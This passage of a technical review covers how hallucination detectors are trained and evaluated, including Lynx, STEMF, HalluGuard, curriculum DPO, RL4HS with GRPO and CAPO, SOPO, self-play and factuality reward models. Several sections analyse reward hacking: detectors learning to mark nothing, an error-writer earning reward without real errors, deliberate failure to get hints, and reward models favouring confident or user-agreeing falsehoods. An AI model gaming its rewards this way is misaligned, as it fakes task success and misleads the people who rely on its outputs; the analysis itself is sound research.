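Here y is 1 for a text with an error and 0 for a correct one. For the corrupted passage, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. This format takes little compute to run, and developers can make the detector stricter or more lenient by moving the cut-off for p. But p doesn't show where an error is or why the detector flagged it. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) consider such classifiers unsuitable for businesses such as banks, where regulations can require a justification for each decision.

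Token tagging gives spans directly. It applies the same loss to every token and averages the results, but nearly all tokens are correct. Only one of the 15 words in the Curie passage is wrong, so a tagger that marks nothing gets 93% of the words right. Developers can compensate by giving wrong tokens more weight in the loss.

A generated verdict uses the model's ordinary ability to write, and the loss adds up over the tokens of the desired output:

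> L = − Σ log p(token | input, earlier output tokens)

The sum normally leaves out the input, because the model shouldn't learn to write the corrupted passage itself. This is the most flexible format, and FAVA uses it to return a whole passage with its errors marked and corrected. It is also slower, and the output can be malformed. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case, in which Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 3.3% on the paper's test before fine-tuning and 77.8% after it. Guessing would have scored far more than 3.3%, but the model didn't produce the required format before fine-tuning. Much of its apparent gain therefore came from learning the format rather than from getting better at finding errors.

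If the explanation has 50 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict is only one of 51 terms in the loss, so training mainly teaches the model to imitate explanations, which can still be useful. ClearCheck, trained on answers with and without reasoning, did equally well with either. HalluGuard, which Bergeron and colleagues trained only on answers with reasoning, dropped from 75.7% to 67.6% when they switched the reasoning off. If a detector will have to answer without reasoning, its training data should probably include answers without reasoning.

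### Adapters, clean text and the decision threshold

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

> W′ = W + (α / r) × B A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The factor α sets how strongly their product changes W. Qiu and colleagues used a rank of 16 and an α of 32 to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HALUCHECK texts, with three passes over each training set. Full training can change a model more, but it is more likely to damage the model's other abilities. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Bergeron and colleagues compared the two methods, so the main argument for LoRA is still that it uses less memory.

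Each of Qiu and colleagues' training sets had 2,500 correct and 2,500 corrupted texts. An even split is common, and it prevents the model from lowering its loss by always giving the more frequent answer. Including both versions of each passage also prevents the model from using the topic to predict the label.

Qiu and colleagues removed the "uncertain" option for training, so the model had to answer yes or no even about facts it hadn't stored. On texts about those facts, the model can lower its loss only by learning patterns in the planted errors. Keeping the option would require labeling which facts the model knows, and those facts differ from model to model.

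A detector trained on an even split also overestimates the chance of an error in ordinary text. If the errors themselves look the same in both places, the correction is:

> Corrected odds = reported odds × (real odds / training odds)

Suppose the detector gives a text a 0.9 probability of being wrong, which is odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, but at a base rate of 5% the real odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. At this base rate, a text is more likely wrong than right only if the detector's output is above 0.95. Developers can also set such a threshold for a generated verdict by using the probability of the word "true" rather than only the word itself. This may work less well when the model writes an explanation before its verdict, since reasoning can make a model overconfident.

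### Lynx and explanations from a stronger model

Lynx, a detector from 2024, learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote. It checks answers against a document, so it detects faithfulness errors. Ravi and colleagues built its training data in three steps:

1. They took 600 examples from each of four question-answering datasets, 2,400 in total.
2. GPT-4o changed half of the answers subtly, so that they still looked valid but contradicted the document.
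3. GPT-4o explained why each changed answer was wrong and why each original answer was right.

GPT-4o was given the label before it wrote each explanation. For the changed answers, it was also given a description of the change and told not to mention it. The explanation therefore always fits the label, even when the label is wrong. Human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 200 test examples. Most of the errors in those examples were made by the same method as the training errors, so a few percent of the training explanations probably argue for a wrong label.

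Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on HaluBench, Ravi and colleagues' own test, from 80.1% to 87.4%. GPT-4o scored 86.5%. The 8B version improved from 70.4% to 82.9%. The larger model's results depend heavily on where the test errors came from.

| Test set | Source of the errors | Llama 3 70B | Lynx 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4o, as in training | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| CovidQA | GPT-4o, as in training | 85.0% | 97.5% |
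| FinanceBench | GPT-4o, as in training | 72.7% | 81.4% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o, as in training | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, with a different method | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 83.8% | 80.2% |

The four large gains are all on errors that GPT-4o planted the same way as in training. On RAGTruth's natural errors, Lynx did worse than the model it started from, even though RAGTruth was one of the training sources. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth test answers contain an error, so accepting every answer would score 82.2%. When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 more RAGTruth examples to the training data, the score rose to 85.8%.

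*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), a later comparison of detectors, leaves out Lynx's results on DROP, CovidQA, PubMedQA and FinanceBench because it counts all four as training sources. Ravi and colleagues mention FinanceBench in their introduction but not in their description of the training set.

The training was also very short. With batches of 256, three passes over 2,400 examples come to about 28 updates. The published settings include a 100-update warm-up to the full learning rate, so training would have ended well before reaching that rate. Such a brief run is more likely to have taught the model what kind of answer to reject than to have taught it many facts.

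### STEMF: a detector that learns from its own judgments

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, trained detectors without a stronger teacher or human labels. In the basic version of their method, STEMF, one model does all the writing:

1. The model summarises a wikiHow article.
2. It rewrites the article with contradictory instructions and summarises that version too. Sentences from the second summary count as unfaithful to the original article.
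3. The detector, which starts as the same model, judges each sentence against the original article. It writes a reason and then an error category.
4. If the verdict matches the expected label, the judgment becomes a training example. If not, the detector gets up to two more attempts.
5. Fine-tuning with LoRA produces a new detector, and the process repeats with another 1,000 articles.

Unlike GPT-4o in the Lynx data, the detector isn't given the label when it writes its reason. The filter in step 4 has the usual drawback of automatic checks, which is that the detector trains mostly on cases it can already get right, even if only on the third attempt.

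Alfano and colleagues tested the detectors on summaries and answers in seven languages, written by models and labelled by people. The table shows average balanced accuracy after training on English only.

| Model | Before training | First run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |

For comparison, MiniCheck-7B scored 76.1% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.0%, both without this training. The first run of Qwen2.5-7B beat MiniCheck-7B, but its three-run average didn't. Averaging also shrinks Gemma's gain from 2.9 points to 1.9. The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is still large, and since nobody planted the test errors, it is better evidence than most of Lynx's gains.

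Planting errors by rewriting the article worked better than editing finished sentences. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the errors, rewritten articles raised balanced accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7.2 for edited sentences. Edited sentences raised it by nearly as much, 9.6 points, when the 72B model wrote them. Alfano and colleagues had noticed that the 7B model had trouble inserting errors.

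When Alfano and colleagues replaced half of the planted data with human-labelled summaries from FRANK, the gain fell from 10 points to 8, even though FRANK was also one of the tests. They suggest that the wikiHow data leads to better generalisation. Training adapters only in the middle half of the model's layers gave about the same result as training them in every layer (11.1 points against 10.7) and halved the memory needed for the adapters.

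Training on English helped most on average, with a gain of 7.8 points across five starting models. Training on all seven languages gained 6.2 points. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, started at about 56% and ended between 69% and 72% whichever languages it was trained on. This suggests that it learned more about how to do the task than about any particular language. Qwen2.5-3B, however, lost 10 points after training on German alone.

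### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the desired output. Preference training also shows it an undesired one for the same input. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss for each pair:

> L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w) / π(l) ) − log( π₀(w) / π₀(l) ) ] )

The preferred output is w and the rejected one is l. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

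For the corrupted Curie passage, w could be "1921 is wrong" and l could be "no error". Suppose the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The loss begins at 0.69 because the model being trained is still identical to the starting model. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.61. It would also fall to 0.61 if the probabilities became 0.2 and 0.05, because the loss depends only on their ratio. The model would then give most of its probability to other outputs, including malformed ones.

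Bergeron and colleagues used a variant called ORPO, which guards against this by adding the usual cross-entropy loss on the preferred output. They had Llama 3.3 70B write one claim for each of 86,024 web documents, with half of the claims unsupported. Qwen3-32B then wrote the preferred judgment of each claim, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. After filtering, they trained Qwen3-4B on the remaining 75,360 pairs.

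The resulting detector, HalluGuard, had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 73.8% for Qwen3-4B. Almost all of the gain came from two of the eleven datasets, WiCE (up 11.2 points) and ClaimVerify (up 8.8). Scores fell on five others and barely changed on RAGTruth.

Bergeron and colleagues also report that the score drops to 48.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone, and they conclude that preference training is crucial. But 48.1% is worse than guessing, and far worse than the model did with no training. They counted any output that wasn't in the exact required format as wrong, so the low score is probably due to formatting errors. That makes it weak evidence of how well a working supervised detector would do.

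### The curriculum-trained HaluCheck models

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) combined DPO with a curriculum that puts easy examples before hard ones. The resulting HaluCheck models are unrelated to the HALUCHECK benchmark.

Their data came from HaluEval and from MedHallu, a set of medical questions. *MedHallu* (2025) describes 10,000 questions with planted wrong answers. Pandit and colleagues ranked the errors with MiniCheck, which estimates the probability that a document supports an answer:

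1. MiniCheck scores each wrong answer against its document. A high score means that the error fooled MiniCheck, so it counts as hard.
2. Errors with a score below 0.25 drop out as too easy.
3. The rest go into training in order of rising score.

For the Curie passage, an answer giving a Chemistry prize in 1867 would probably be dropped, while one giving a Chemistry prize in 1903 might come late in training because that year appears in the document. The hardest group could also contain answers that the document supports and that are therefore mislabeled. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, since leaving out everything above 0.75 lowered the larger model's accuracy on MedHallu from 78.2% to 70.4%.

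Pandit and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 17,000 pairs, using LoRA with a rank of 8. The paper is unclear about what the models learned to prefer. Its formal definition refers to "class completions", which suggests that the pairs were verdicts, but its algorithm always ranks the correct answer above the hallucinated one. Training on pairs of answers would teach a model to write correct answers, and any skill at judging them would be a side effect.

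The 3B model did well on both tests.

| Model | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.499 | 56.6% | 0.726 | 73.2% |
| Curriculum-trained HaluCheck 3B | 0.759 | 78.2% | 0.753 | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 77.2% | 0.862 | 86.7% |

Another table in the paper gives the HaluEval F1 as 0.733, which fits the reported precision and accuracy better. If that figure is right, F1 hardly improved on HaluEval, though accuracy rose by 3.5 points. The MedHallu gain is much larger, but its size is uncertain. The scores for untrained Llama 3.2 3B imply that 56% of the test answers were wrong, while those for GPT-4o imply 43%, so the models may not have been tested on the same items or scored by the same rules. Pandit and colleagues also chose the 0.25 cut-off by its F1 on the test sets, which favours their own model.

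Much of the improvement didn't depend on carefully made errors. The 3B model reached 71.7% on MedHallu with a model's ordinary failed answers as the rejected outputs. The planted errors added 6.5 points.

Transfer to datasets outside the training data was modest. These tests come from HaluBench, where half the answers are wrong.

| Model | DROP | CovidQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.2% |
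| Curriculum-trained HaluCheck 3B | 57.3% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 58.2% | 75.2% | 70.7% |

The 3B model improved on all three, but its scores stayed closer to chance than to the 78.2% it reached on MedHallu. It improved least on PubMedQA, even though MedHallu's questions come from the same collection. The untrained 8B model scored higher than the 3B model on all three, according to measurements by Ravi and colleagues.

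To test the curriculum, Pandit and colleagues compared it with random sampling. The 3B model's F1 was 0.759 on MedHallu and 0.753 on HaluEval with the curriculum, against 0.694 and 0.631 with random sampling. Both differences are large, but the random version did worse on HaluEval than the untrained model, which suggests something else went wrong in that run. They also mention selecting the errors at random, so the two versions may have used different errors as well as a different order. They report only F1 for this comparison, not accuracy.

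### Signs of a failed run

The 1B model is a good example. The paper's text gives its F1 on MedHallu as 0.711, but the tables consistently give 0.664, with a precision P of 0.511 and an accuracy of 0.527. Its recall R follows from F1 and precision:

> R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.95

Every wrong verdict is either a missed error or a false alarm, so these figures also reveal the share p of test answers that were wrong:

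> 1 − accuracy = p × [ (1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P ]

The solution is p = 0.49. This fits the data, because each MedHallu entry has one correct and one hallucinated answer, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests. At this base rate, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.66, almost the same as the trained model's.

The same calculation for the other results shows what training changed. Recall and specificity in the table are derived from the published scores.

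| 1B model | F1 | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallu, before | 0.108 | 49.4% | 6% | 91% |
| MedHallu, after | 0.664 | 52.7% | 95% | 12% |
| HaluEval, before | 0.366 | 46.6% | 31% | 62% |
| HaluEval, after | 0.611 | 46.8% | 84% | 10% |

On HaluEval, F1 rose by two thirds while accuracy stayed below 50%. The model went from flagging a minority of answers to flagging nearly all of them, without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Rising F1 with flat accuracy on any balanced test is therefore a warning that the model may only be flagging more answers. Near-total recall is another warning, unless specificity is also high. On MedHallu, the model did learn a little, because although it accepted only about 85 of every 1,000 answers, about 60 of those 85 were correct.

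Choosing settings by F1 can select the worse detector. Another 1B run, which kept the easy errors and left out the hardest, had an F1 of 0.404 on MedHallu but an accuracy of 59.6%, the highest of the four 1B runs. Choosing by balanced accuracy would have favoured this run on MedHallu.

The third sign is a **collapse in performance on another dataset**, which can happen even when training looks successful. Pandit and colleagues trained the 3B model on each dataset separately.

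| Training data | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| MedHallu only | 78.4% | 59.3% |
| HaluEval only | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 78.2% | 76.7% |

Fine-tuning on MedHallu alone gave the best score on MedHallu but lowered the HaluEval score by almost 14 points compared with no fine-tuning. Training on the combined datasets removed this drop, but neither test was then new to the model. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested their fine-tuned models on English text from outside the HALUCHECK benchmark.

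## Training a detector to reason with reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a detector on explanations requires written examples, usually from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning requires only labels. The detector writes several chains of thought about the same passage, a program scores each final verdict against the label, and training reinforces the chains that led to better verdicts. In the simplest version, the program doesn't score the reasoning itself, so the detector develops its own way of checking a text, which may or may not be sound.

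### Scoring outputs against each other

The detectors in this section all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. Researchers introduced GRPO in DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. The older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, and that model is typically as large as the one in training. As *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) explains, GRPO saves this memory by sampling a group of outputs for the same input and comparing each one with the group's average:

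> Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a document gives 1911 for Curie's Chemistry prize, and a detector checks the corrupted passage four times. The reward for each check is the span-F1 of the words the detector marks.

| Marked as wrong | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "1921" | 1 | +1.28 |
| "in 1921" | 0.73 | +0.67 |
| "1903" | 0 | −0.98 |
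| Nothing | 0 | −0.98 |

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps a single output that scored well by chance from changing the model too much.

Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a vague chain of thought that ends with "1921" is reinforced as strongly as a careful one that ends with the same answer. If all four outputs earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that passage.

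### RL4HS and the best of many attempts

Su and colleagues, from National Taiwan University and Apple, used GRPO in October 2025 to train a detector called RL4HS. They first tested whether reasoning helps models without this training mark errors in RAGTruth. A single chain of thought helped Qwen3-8B a little but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged a span-F1 of 16.2 with reasoning and 16.0 with direct answers.

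Su and colleagues then sampled up to 100 outputs per passage and kept the one with the highest span-F1. The advantage of chain of thought over direct answers grew as they sampled more outputs. They concluded that the models could already reach accurate answers by reasoning but did so too rarely, and that reinforcement learning could make them do so more often.

Picking the best output requires the labels, though, so nobody could use this method on new text. Chains of thought may also make the answers more varied, which would raise the best score even if the reasoning were poor. The experiment shows that the samples include good outputs to reinforce, which is all GRPO needs, but it doesn't show why those outputs were good.

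Su and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 5,534 RAGTruth responses with errors and 6,725 without, weighted so that both classes counted equally. Each model wrote 16 outputs for each response. They skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because RAGTruth contains marked spans but no written reasoning.

### Why the detector learns to mark nothing

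A detector earns the full reward of 1 on a passage with no errors by marking nothing, but on a passage with an error it has to mark the erroneous words and get the boundaries nearly right. The table shows how this affects training on one correct and one corrupted Curie passage, with four outputs for each.

| Output | Reward, correct passage | Advantage | Reward, corrupted passage | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
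| Marks nothing | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Marks nothing | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Marks "1903" | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Marks "in" and the second year | 0 | −1.00 | 0.73 | +1.73 |

Across both passages, outputs that mark nothing have an average advantage of +0.21, and outputs that mark something average −0.21. Training therefore pushes the detector towards marking nothing, even though half of the passages contain an error. Su and colleagues found the same imbalance in the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on all three RAGTruth tasks. During GRPO training, the model's precision stayed fairly high but its recall gradually fell.

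They call this reward hacking, which means earning reward without getting better at the intended task. A detector that is still bad at locating errors earns more reward by marking nothing, and then gets less practice at marking errors. Marking nothing is the right answer for a correct passage, so the detector isn't exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

Lowering the reward for correctly reporting no errors has no effect in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. If the reward drops from 1 to 0.5, the rewards for the correct passage become 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1.

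Su and colleagues instead scale the advantage after this division, in a variant they call class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO). They multiply every advantage for passages without errors by 0.5, a value they chose using validation data. In the example, the advantages for the correct passage shrink to +0.5 and −0.5. The average advantage is now −0.04 for marking nothing and +0.04 for marking something, so training no longer pushes the model towards marking nothing.

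CAPO's scaling factor, as Su and colleagues describe it, depends only on whether the passage contains an error, so it is the same for every output in a group. In effect, CAPO gives correct passages half as much weight in training. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *SOPO* that scaling advantages after the division is mathematically unsound, because a group's advantages may no longer average zero. That could happen if the factor differed within a group, but multiplying all of a group's advantages by the same factor keeps their average at zero.

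### Effects on precision and recall

Su and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that a smaller reward for correctly flagging nothing does have an effect. The table gives averages over the three RAGTruth tasks for the 7B model.

| Training method | Recall | Precision | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 47.3 | 64.9 | 54.2 |
| No division, full reward for silence | 45.8 | 64.1 | 53.1 |
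| No division, reward of 0.5 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
| No division, reward of 0.1 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| CAPO | 51.2 | 62.9 | 55.9 |

CAPO raised recall by about four points and lowered precision by two. Without the division, lowering the reward for silence also raised recall, and the 0.5 version scored slightly above ordinary GRPO. Su and colleagues describe this approach as inferior to both GRPO and CAPO, which is too harsh because its best version and CAPO differed by only 1.2 points.

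CAPO's lead over GRPO is uncertain. On question answering it scored 1.4 points higher, but its score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. On summaries it scored slightly lower. It was clearly better only on descriptions of businesses, where span-F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4 and the standard deviations were at most 0.5. Nearly two thirds of those test responses contain an error, so marking too little text lowers a detector's score most on that task.

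When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, span-F1 averaged 59.5 with GRPO and 59.8 with CAPO over ten test runs. In the single run for which they report precision and recall, CAPO again had higher recall (58.7 against 55.1) and lower precision (62.2 against 66.4). CAPO therefore still shifted the model towards marking more errors, but its gain in span-F1 almost disappeared. Its advantage was larger on LLM-AggreFact without the RAGTruth claims, where balanced accuracy was 75.3% with CAPO and 72.6% with GRPO.

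### Comparison with general reasoning models

RL4HS scored higher than much larger models that had no training on this task.

| Detector | Average span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL4HS, 14B | 58.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| o3 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.5 | 33.6 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 71.2 |
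| Qwen3-14B | 33.7 | 36.2 | 32.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.3 | 53.3 | 9.0 |

GPT-5 marked 71% of the text that RAGTruth's annotators had marked, compared with 51% for the 7B version of RL4HS. GPT-5's F1 was lower because it also marked a lot of text that the annotators hadn't. Some of those marks were surely false alarms, but others could be wider boundaries or statements that the annotators let pass. The prompt didn't give the general models a definition of a hallucination, a rule about how much text to mark, or any examples, while RL4HS had learned from thousands of the annotators' decisions. The comparison therefore shows that a small trained model can match this dataset's labels better than o3 or GPT-5 with that prompt, but not that it is better at finding errors. Much stronger general models have appeared since.

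The supervised baseline answered without reasoning, so RL4HS's 5.8-point lead over it combines the effects of reasoning and a different training method. At 14 billion parameters, the lead shrinks to 2.9 points.

Su and colleagues did not compare RL4HS with LettuceDetect, a strong competitor that tags each token as supported or unsupported without writing any reasoning. Dong and colleagues recalculated the RL4HS scores by pooling all three tasks, the usual method for RAGTruth, and compared them with LettuceDetect's published results. The larger LettuceDetect model scored 58.9, against 56.9 for the 7B version of RL4HS and 58.3 for the 14B version. LettuceDetect was much better on question answering but much worse on summaries, where it scored 44.6 against 57.6 for the 14B version of RL4HS.

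To test whether the skill transfers, Su and colleagues trained a 7B detector on two of the RAGTruth tasks and tested it on the third. They report that it beat the Qwen models, QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini on every held-out task, and was competitive with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. They conclude that a detector needs reasoning learned specifically for this task. This is good evidence that RL4HS learned more than the quirks of one kind of text. But the same six models wrote the responses for all three tasks, and the labels follow the same guidelines, so the detector could have carried over labeling habits as well as reasoning. Su and colleagues didn't run the same test on a detector trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which would have helped distinguish the two.

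### What the trained detector writes

In one example from Su and colleagues, a description of a restaurant says that it offers catering. The business data mentions event planning but not catering. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the data listed catering services, and it marked nothing. RL4HS correctly marked the span "catering services".

The chain of thought doesn't show a systematic check of the claim against the data, although Su and colleagues present it as one. It labels the claim inconsistent without naming any entry in the data, then includes "typo or misinterpretation" as a possible explanation. The verdict is right, but a reader couldn't use the explanation to confirm it. This kind of output is to be expected when the reward depends only on the marked span.

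In a better example, RL4HS checked an answer comparing red and white blood cells statement by statement and marked the sentence about the cells' shapes, because none of the three supplied passages mentioned shape. Red blood cells are disk-shaped, so this is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. Su and colleagues also describe a common mistake, in which the detector incorrectly converts opening hours between the 24-hour and 12-hour clocks.

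### Hints for passages that the detector always gets wrong

If a detector misses an error in every output, all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages. The hardest passages then teach it nothing. Dong and colleagues, from the company Patsnap, address this with a teacher model that gives hints during training. Their method, SOPO, works as follows:

1. The detector, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes its reasoning and marks the errors.
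2. If its reward is below 0.6, it gets a hint with a probability of 60%. The teacher, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sees the right answer and points out the first faulty step. It then asks a leading question without revealing the answer.
3. The detector tries again, up to a total of six attempts.
4. The final reward is the average over all attempts, minus 20% for each attempt after the first.

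For the corrupted Curie passage, the teacher might hint that the detector checked only the Physics prize, and ask which year the document gives for Chemistry. The deduction in step 4 discourages the detector from failing on purpose to get a hint. During testing, the detector has one attempt and no teacher.

Before reinforcement learning, Dong and colleagues trained the detector with supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought from Gemini 2.5 Flash, selecting those with high span-F1. The table gives pooled RAGTruth scores, including an F1 for the simpler task of judging whether a response contains any error.

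| Training of Qwen3-4B | Span-F1 | Yes-or-no F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | Not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| GRPO | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| CAPO | 60.4 | 83.9 |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 84.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement in span-F1. GRPO added 1.5 points and SOPO added 4.6. None of the three reinforcement learning methods made much difference to the yes-or-no verdict on whether a text contains an error. On these figures, reinforcement learning mainly taught the detector to locate errors, so developers who need only the verdict would have gained almost nothing from it.

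SOPO scored 3.6 points higher than CAPO over ten test runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 5.8. The interval covers variation between test runs and test items but not between training runs, because Dong and colleagues trained each detector only once. Training the detectors again could change the gap. SOPO's outputs averaged 751 tokens, compared with 1,250 for GRPO, and this reduction cut the time per verdict by almost half.

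Two of their other experiments tested the effect of revealing the answer during training. When the teacher could reveal the correct facts in its hints, rewards rose faster at first, but the final score on the test set was 61.7 instead of 63.3. In the other experiment, the teacher saw the labels and wrote complete explanations for 10,000 responses, and the detector learned to imitate them. Its span-F1 was 50.1, compared with 58.7 from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lynx also learned from explanations of this kind. An explanation written to fit a known answer can leave out the search for the error, which a detector has to do on new text.

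### Rewarding the explanation as well

*FaithLens* (2025) describes a detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. Its training also starts with supervised fine-tuning, using explanations from the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper gives two reasons for adding GRPO: a fine-tuned model easily memorises simple training examples, and its explanations can be correct but unclear or uninformative. The reward therefore depends on both the verdict and the quality of the explanation.

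FaithLens reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector has an average macro F1 of 86.4 on the version of LLM-AggreFact that Seo and colleagues cleaned, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, the model that supplied the detector's explanations. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but matching a far larger model is a good result for a detector of this size.

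### Training against a model that writes harder errors

Planted errors become less useful once a detector can find them all. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) trains two copies of the same model in turn, one to write errors and the other to detect them. The writer is given a document and answers a question, and the detector judges the answer ten times. The writer's reward is the share of verdicts that are wrong, or zero if all ten are wrong. This favours errors that are difficult but possible to find. The detector then trains on the new errors, with a reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no verdict and 0 otherwise.

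The writer can earn reward without introducing an error, because a detector that accepts a correct answer counts as fooled. Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it lacks the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalise refusals and empty phrases. None of the answers in a sample of ten contained a real error without the first check, whereas 90% did with all the safeguards. The contrast is large, though such a small sample gives only a rough idea of the quality.

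The table shows the results on RAGTruth for Qwen2.5-7B, as average F1 scores for the yes-or-no verdict.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasons first, fine-tuned on its own best chains of thought | 67.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on RAGTruth labels | 70.1 |
| The same, after three rounds of self-play | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 74.5 |
| Answers directly, supervised fine-tuning on RAGTruth | 78.9 |
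| The same, after one round of self-play | 80.5 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that a small model matched GPT-4o without learning from anyone else's explanations. But the same model did better still when it learned to answer directly, without reasoning. Self-play helped both versions. Reasoning seems to have hurt performance here, perhaps because a 7-billion-parameter model writes poor explanations when it has only its own to learn from.

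They also tested whether the writer needs to keep improving, this time with Qwen3-4B on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact.

| Training | Macro F1, improving writer | Macro F1, fixed writer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| After round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

In the first round, errors from an untrained writer were nearly as useful as those from a trained one. In the second, more training on the untrained writer's errors lowered the detector's score by almost ten points, leaving it far worse than before any reinforcement learning. Each version was trained only once, so a failed run could have caused the drop. The detector could also have fitted itself to one writer's error patterns. In that case, its reward would not reveal the problem, because it would still be getting that writer's errors right.

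## Reward models that score factual accuracy

When developers train a detector with reinforcement learning, they base its rewards on labels. They can then use the trained detector as a reward model, which provides the rewards for training another model (the generator) to write fewer errors. The generator can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Learning a score from pairs

To turn choices between two responses to the same prompt into scores, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model from 1952:

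> P(chosen beats rejected) = e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected))
>
> L = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Here r is the score and L is the loss that training lowers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct Curie passage a score of 2 and the corrupted one a score of 1. These scores imply a 73% chance that the correct passage was the chosen one, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the difference between them. A score of 2 therefore means little by itself. To judge a single passage, developers have to use labelled texts to find a cut-off, and one cut-off may not suit every prompt, since training only compares responses to the same prompt.

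A reward model's training loss measures how well its scores predict people's preferences, not whether the answers are true. Suppose people compare "She won it in 1921, without question" with "I believe it was 1911", which is correct. One in five knows the date and picks the correct answer, and the others pick the more confident one. The false answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so the loss is lowest when the model scores it log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, higher than the correct answer. The same would happen if the user had suggested 1921 and people preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

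Two experiments with judges of general quality fit this account. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B against a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, although wrong answers to short questions fell slightly. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with a judge that assessed coherence first and accuracy second. The trained model's text won 86.3% of comparisons with the original model's, but its factuality score rose only from 42.3 to 43.6. This evidence is indirect, because both judges were prompted models rather than reward models trained on human choices, and neither experiment tested agreement with a user's mistake.

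### Picking the accurate answer out of four

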